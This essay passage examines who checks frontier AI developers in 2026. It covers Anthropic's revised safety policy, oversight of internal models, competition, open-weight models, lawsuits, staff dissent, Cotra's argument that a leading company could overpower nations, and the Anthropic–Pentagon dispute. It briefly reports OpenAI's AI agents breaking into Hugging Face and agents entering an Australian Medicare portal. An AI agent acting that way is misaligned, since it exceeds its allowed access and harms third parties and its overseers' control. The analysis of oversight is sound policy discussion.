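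On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits the pause commitment. The new text separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold on automated AI research applies to a model that could achieve two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

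Anthropic gave its reasons for withdrawing the promise in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before any event had tested it.

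The loss was smaller than it looked. The policy had contained an escape clause since its first version, and Anthropic broadened it in the second so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who criticizes the change, agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it in silence. Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

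The case is better evidence about who could hold Anthropic to its word. The promise was meant to protect the public, but the public was not a party to it. An American agency that wants to change a safety regulation usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court if someone sues. Anthropic put its new policy into effect the day it announced it, and had revised it three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain material changes to it, but lets them decide most of the content.

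In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

### What runs inside the company

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test it, at least from the outside. But a developer can already use an unreleased model internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, while outsiders may not know the model exists. Any dangerous capabilities the model has are available to staff from the day they begin to use it, and to anyone who steals it.

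Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic needs an independent reviewer to examine a report only if the model passes the very high threshold for automated research and the company has removed a significant part of the text. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". They add that no other frontier developer explains its decisions about internal models in a structured way, so outsiders know even less about those developers' models.

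The policy recommends that companies reaching the automated research threshold adopt controls to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing internal models. Buterin fears that a very small group of these same people could use AI to control a country. But the controls are only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. That could catch a rogue engineer but would do less about a chief executive with authority over the people reading the logs.

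SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But the office has to rely on the developer's assessment, and the law gives it no power to halt anything. Universities can't easily check developers either, because academic researchers mostly study what companies choose to show them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in a journal of international law, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

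Keeping a model secret probably leaves other people with fewer alternatives than any other decision developers make alone. A hospital without Mythos could use a weaker tool, and readers who disliked the new safety policy could say so publicly, but people cannot object to a model they have never heard of.

### When the public hears of an accident

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's reporting. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source and moved to contain them. It published its detailed account 37 days later, on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published reports.

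OpenAI therefore investigated itself, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, investigated with its cooperation. Neither group has a legal right to a developer's records, so they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in, because no law required it to. The arrangement illustrates Hale's point, since the records are private property and the state will keep out any investigator the owner has not invited. Congress can override that with a subpoena, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, about eight weeks after the attack.

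Another case took longer to reach the authorities. In June 2026 AI agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. A delay like that can mean that nobody noticed the intrusion, or that somebody noticed and waited to report it. The first problem calls for better monitoring and the second for a legal deadline for reporting. A government that depends on the responsible company for its information would find it hard to tell which had happened.

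Existing reporting laws do not fit such cases well. Australia's data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal data to notify, not the company whose software entered its system. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but most of its definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering these cases. It requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to report serious incidents without undue delay, though a developer might argue that an unreleased model is not on the market.

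No American agency has a duty to investigate accidents involving frontier AI like the National Transportation Safety Board's duty to investigate plane crashes. After a crash in the United States, the airline must notify the board immediately, and the board's investigators can then enter the site and inspect records without the airline's consent. This power is fairly modest, since the board cannot fine anyone or ground a plane.

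### Who controls the companies

If a developer can make such decisions alone, it matters who can overrule the people who run it, and that differs from company to company.

| Developer | Who can choose the directors | What complicates this |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held just over half the votes in 2025 | Most of their votes come from shares that carry ten votes each |
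| Meta | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who held about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 | He owned only about an eighth of the shares |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors of the business and can remove them | Microsoft held about 27 per cent after the restructuring of October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members own no shares can elect a majority of the board | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without its members' consent |

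At Alphabet and Meta, the other shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot outvote the founders. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to put someone other than investors in charge, with uneven results. OpenAI's directors had the formal right to dismiss Altman, a decision that alarmed Buterin, but that right gave them little power over the people the company depended on. Altman was back within five days, partly because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff who were threatening to leave.

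Public officials have had some influence over developers. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities and corporations to negotiate conditions, including that a safety committee of the foundation could halt a model's release. Anthropic has a similar internal check. Its board and its trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead with a model partly on the ground that other companies' models are already as dangerous.

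Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But in Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance the two. An outsider harmed by an AI agent could not bring such a suit to challenge how the directors had weighed the risk.

### Limits that applied anyway

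None of these cases proves that a developer used its power badly. Anthropic held back a model it could have sold widely. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in August. A public body might have made the same choices more slowly or made worse ones.

This power also differs from a state's. *Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which by its account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. It concedes that today's companies lack that economic and military power but argues that they have greater cultural and political influence.

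Developers also had their own reasons to behave well. A company that loses its customers' data suffers in the market. Anthropic's critics read its new safety policy closely within days. Williams and Freund think deploying a model in breach of the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation.

The evidence is also lopsided because it comes mostly from companies that published something, and Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes more than most. A developer that wrote no safety policy and disclosed no accidents would have left much less to criticise. Reputation and competition put pressure on developers only over what people can see. Outsiders often learn about the rest from employees who speak out, and Sharma and Monalisa argue in the Indian Express that the public should not have to depend on such employees. These pressures are therefore likely to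 be weakest for internal models and for accidents that the victim has not noticed.

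## Can competition, open models and ordinary law check developers instead?

Even without an oversight body, a developer faces checks beyond concern for its reputation. Rivals can take its customers, and people can run an open-weight model instead of the developer's. Courts can make it pay for harm, and its employees can refuse to go along or warn the public. Libertarians mostly trust rivals and courts, while decentralists mostly trust open models. If these checks are strong enough, the critics are wrong that only a capable state can restrain developers.

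### Rival companies

A company with close rivals cannot treat its customers badly for long, because they will leave. Competition also limits how long one developer can withhold a capability, which is why Anthropic expected its head start with Mythos Preview to be short.

The leading developers' best models are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The uncertainty around each score is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Meta. A gap of 8 points in this data corresponds to about four months, so Meta was perhaps two months behind OpenAI.

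The lead also changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much more than three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. These figures track models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be a company replacing its own best model.

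Analysts disagree about whether this will last. Training costs keep rising, which shuts out newcomers, and a popular model brings in users whose data can improve the next one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that the industry seems likely to become less competitive. In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, Jamison (2026) calls the fear of a few dominant firms "mostly wrong". So far the rankings support Jamison's view, since leads have become shorter while training has become more expensive.

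But the rankings only cover models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that people can switch models easily. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he worries about the personal agent that knows its user's preferences and acts through their bank, calendar and email. Leaving an agent like that is much harder. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. A financial crash could also end the rivalry. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the AI boom to the railroads and warns that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust.

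Even if competition stays as fierce as it is now, it mostly protects customers, and only against what they can see.

### Open-weight models

A rival developer can close a customer's account, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

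Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, up from three months and 7 points in its previous measurement in October 2025. The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. Epoch AI estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months in October.

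These figures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A short lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a different index, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. No index can score a model that a developer keeps to itself, so open models are further behind the best models developers have than behind the ones they sell.

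Open models' lag may matter little for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. A business that dislikes a developer's prices or terms therefore has an alternative.

Decentralists should be less comfortable about who publishes these models. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 151.6, while the best American open-weight model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 140.8. The check therefore depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to release their weights, and decentralists have no reason to trust the government those companies operate under. Some already withhold their stronger models. Alibaba published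 the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025 but offered the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, only through its own servers.

Open publication spreads danger along with power. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such progress has made it moot whether one company should restrict a capability. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. For models with dangerous capabilities, it calls the risk of misuse after open release persistent and irreversible.

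Open models are a good check on a developer that refuses to serve people or charges them too much, but they do nothing to stop a developer from causing harm. They also add publishers who cannot recall a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Ordinary law

Thierer would rather rely on laws that apply to every business than on a regulator for AI. Tort law lets injured people sue a company that was careless or sold a defective product, and the prospect of paying damages should make the company careful beforehand. Contract law helps a developer's customers, though standard terms usually cap what they can recover. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Antitrust law forbids companies to monopolise a market by excluding rivals or to agree with rivals not to compete.

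State governments used several of these laws against OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product liability counts as the most consequential. If ChatGPT counts as a product, a plaintiff may have to prove only that it was defective, not that OpenAI was careless. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

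The attack on Hugging Face widened the conflict. On 4 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". They told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena the same month.

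On 14 October, eight states, most of which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They accuse the company of harming children and misleading the public about its safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

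On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the investigation told *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make top executives testify. The FTC is concerned about possible harm to consumers. News reports up to the end of November mention no FTC lawsuit.

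These cases are the best evidence that existing law can do some of an oversight body's work. METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI chose to show them, but a company that ignores a subpoena can be taken to court. Private plaintiffs can also demand documents, and OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits.

The law is slow, however, for the AI industry, where the lead lasts seven weeks. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over the effects of its social networks on children, and Meta settled for $18 billion in August 2026. The settlement's safety measures don't bind Meta's competitors. Antitrust law has been slower still. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser, partly because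 AI companies had become serious competitors.

Consumer protection law also covers some of the problem poorly. A deception case needs a misleading statement or omission, so a developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives the FTC more to challenge than one that publishes nothing. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it has to show that they cause or are likely to cause consumers substantial injury. An unreleased model used carelessly inside a company may cause no injury at first and later harm many people.

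According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, a state judge would become something like a licensing authority. The judge would have no technical staff and would have to choose between each side's hired experts. Libertarians who prefer courts to agencies because courts only punish past wrongs should find this demand alarming.

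Ordinary law is also state power. The attorneys general who sued are mostly elected politicians, and they hold powers that CAISI lacks. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, and President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, the independent evaluator. There may be good reasons to investigate METR, but a private organisation that checks developers could come to depend on the government's goodwill.

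A libertarian can still defend ordinary law on Hayek's grounds. Its rules are general, and the government has to prove its case to a judge it does not control, so it is safer than letting an official approve models at his discretion. But ordinary law also relies on the state to check developers.

### Employees

Employees know about unreleased models and unreported accidents that rivals, customers and courts usually do not know about. A frontier developer also depends on a few hundred researchers whom its competitors would hire, so it may lose them if they disapprove of its conduct.

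Staff have sometimes changed what their company did. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. It then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. The most effective staff action at a frontier developer worked against a check on management, when OpenAI's employees helped to bring back Altman after the board had fired him.

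Resigning in protest harms the employee more than the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it, although he risked losing his shares. OpenAI released former staff from such terms only after the press reported them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May and wrote that safety had come second to products. Each departure informed the public but also removed someone who would have objected the next time.

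California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects staff whose job is to deal with safety risks. An engineer in another department may not be covered.

In July 2026, AI company staff raised concerns about the speed of development in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and there have been more public resignations this year. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions several calls by AI executives and employees for government intervention, especially in frontier model development. People who might be expected to check developers from the inside are therefore asking the government to step in.

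This check may also weaken as AI improves. Buterin worries that rulers will no longer need soldiers and officials who might disobey them. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who needs fewer researchers because AI does more of the research.

### Cotra's objection

So far, the main reason to think that no developer can dominate the others has been that they are close in capability. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, doubts that this will last. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already need it to find and repair flaws in their software as fast as other AI systems can discover them. This works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'.

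Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months will become a much larger lead in capability, because a company will make much more progress each month. Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead, at about the time AI matches human researchers at AI research, would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The police and the army would have to depend on that company, and if it were Anthropic, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and perhaps develop weapons that threatened the American military.

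Suppose, for illustration, that capability, measured by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. A company four months ahead of its rival then has a model that can complete tasks twice as long. If its model can do a task that takes a person two working days, its rival's model can do one that takes a single day.

If AI research makes the leader progress five times faster, the leader goes through five doublings in four months instead of one. A rival that continues at the old pace needs those four months to reach the point where the leader started, and by then the leader is 32 times ahead. When the rival can do a one-day task, the leader can do a task of 32 working days, or more than six weeks.

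The result depends heavily on what happens to the rival. If it speeds up as well, the lead after those four months looks like this:

| Rival's speed, compared with the old pace | Doublings the rival gains in four months | Leader's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 32 times |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 16 times |
| Four times as fast | 4 | 4 times |
| Five times as fast | 5 | 2 times |

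The most natural reply to Cotra is therefore that rivals will accelerate too, since they use similar methods and would be only a few months from the same breakthrough. But the lead stays small only if rivals speed up at almost the same time as the leader. If a rival starts to accelerate only when it reaches the leader's starting point, four months late, the leader is already 32 times ahead. From then on both progress at the same speed, so the gap stops growing but does not close.

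Rivals might keep up with a leading developer because methods leak. Researchers change jobs, companies publish results, and a competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Leaks have probably helped keep the leading companies close together. They would help less if the leader kept its best model internal, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use, or if it relied on AI systems to do its research, since fewer people could then leave for a rival.

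Another reply is that nobody has shown that AI research can accelerate itself in this way. AI already writes code for developers, but experiments also need computing power and time, and adding researchers, human or artificial, does not remove those limits. If AI assistance were already giving one company a runaway advantage, its models should be holding the lead for longer and longer, but the rankings up to this spring showed no such trend. This evidence is of little use, though, for predicting what would happen after AI matched human researchers, which is when Cotra expects the change. She thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI improves from there, which nobody knows.

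If Cotra is right, the other checks would weaken along with competition. Open-weight models are also about four months behind, so a factor of 32 would apply to them too, and to hospitals and software companies that relied on them for defence. A lawsuit that took three years would be about events from a different period. Her essay is therefore more a reason not to assume that today's checks will still work when they are most needed than a reason to dismiss them now.

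### Less power, less time

Keeping several companies equally strong is one possible answer to Cotra's problem, but she points out that it conflicts with making AI safe. A close race leaves companies less room for the research that would keep powerful systems under human control.

A company that is two months ahead of its rivals can spend up to two months on extra tests without falling behind, but one that is level with three others may be overtaken in any week it spends on tests. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in February when it withdrew its promise to pause. Florida's lawsuit similarly alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of its users' safety, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A court has yet to test that claim.

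A company far ahead of its rivals would have plenty of time for safety work, but nobody could make it use that time well. Several closely matched companies can restrain one another's prices and ambitions, but each has a reason to test less than it would like. People who fear a monopoly and people who fear a race disagree partly about which of these failures would be harder to survive.

Laws that apply to every company ease the conflict, because a developer loses less by being careful if its rivals must be careful too. Liability does this to some extent, at least for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for. Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, which would reduce the competitive pressure on all of them, but without an exemption such an agreement might break antitrust law.

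## Can private developers protect citizens from the state?

Private companies might also protect people from the government. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that economic power can offset political power as long as it stays in private hands. A government that wants to use advanced AI against its citizens has to get it from somebody, and a private developer can refuse. The Snowden disclosures are a discouraging precedent, since the companies ended up handing over their users' data. But in 2026 Anthropic openly refused two of the government's demands and the government tried to punish it, so that dispute is the best test of Friedman's idea so far.

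### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the fullest account of the dispute. Neither side contests most of its facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

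The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its users could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The contract prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

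In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do, so this objection might lapse as models improve. Its objection to surveillance is more fundamental. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can legally buy location records that phone apps have collected. Human analysts could never study everyone's records, but an AI could turn them into a profile of each person.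 A clause that allowed every lawful use would allow this profiling.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government, or he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. As Lin later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

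### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon, which sells computing to the Pentagon, from renting computers to Anthropic.

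Agencies that were not involved in the dispute, including the Treasury, the State Department and the regulator of housing lenders, obeyed within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in place.

Hegseth signed the formal designation later, on 3 March, citing 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 provision. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or maliciously alter those systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

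Hegseth relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

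OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that the Pentagon still could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It relied on the contract's references to existing law and policy, on its own technical safeguards, and on its staff's involvement. After public criticism, it added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Amodei was right.

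The Pentagon found a willing supplier faster than it could replace Claude. It kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had also designated it under another law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its challenge to that designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the rest in San Francisco and suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, but the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result.

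| Measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin's permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | The same injunction blocks it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin struck it down |
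| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts | In force, after the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also violated the 2010 statute, which is about adversaries and does not authorise a boycott by every military contractor.

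She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. A copy of Claude does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. In court, the government stopped relying on the claim that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version itself and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Officials with legal authority had acted on a technical mistake that, by Lin's account, Anthropic could easily have corrected if they had asked.

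The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. It upheld the designation on 25 September.

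Much of the case depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The 2010 law refers to an adversary, so the majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* summarises the ruling. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, although Lin had concluded the reverse from the same record.

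Some of the majority's evidence looks weak beside Lin's account. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin, that agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's objection to a military operation. Lin found that an unnamed executive had questioned something about the operation, but that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the punishment that Anthropic did not object. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as also requiring malice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had said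 at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

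The courts ended a ban that reached civilian agencies and a boycott that could have cut Anthropic off from much of American business, and the first relief came within weeks. But Anthropic's win in one court did not make up for its defeat in the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), noted that the government "only had to win once". The March injunction did not protect Anthropic from other parts of the government either, and in June the Commerce Department imposed its export controls.

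The courts did much less for citizens. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it was free to choose another vendor. She protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to sell to other customers.

Even that protection relied on unusually good evidence. Officials seldom announce on social media that they are punishing a company for its arrogance and ideology, as Hegseth did. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic would have had a much harder time challenging the same order if the president had given it quietly and for a routine reason.

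### Who should set the limits?

Policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the government was entitled to cancel the contract but not to try to destroy the company. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. If the government can also ruin the seller for refusing, every company's property depends on pleasing officials. Ball signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined a brief led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also supporting Anthropic (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026).

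Lin's ruling fits Ball's distinction closely, though it is hard to decide where cancelling ends and destroying begins. The surviving designation also affects other companies that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Michael has given a reasonable argument for that. On 20 November he told CNBC that the military's supply chain should not depend on Claude if a weapons manufacturer cannot use it for weapons. However, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. His argument also supports only an exclusion from military work, so it cannot justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

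Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has made the strongest case against Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if the comparison is right, no government could let a private company control the technology on its own terms. In his view, decisions about how to defend the country belong to officials whom voters can remove, rather than to an executive whom they cannot.

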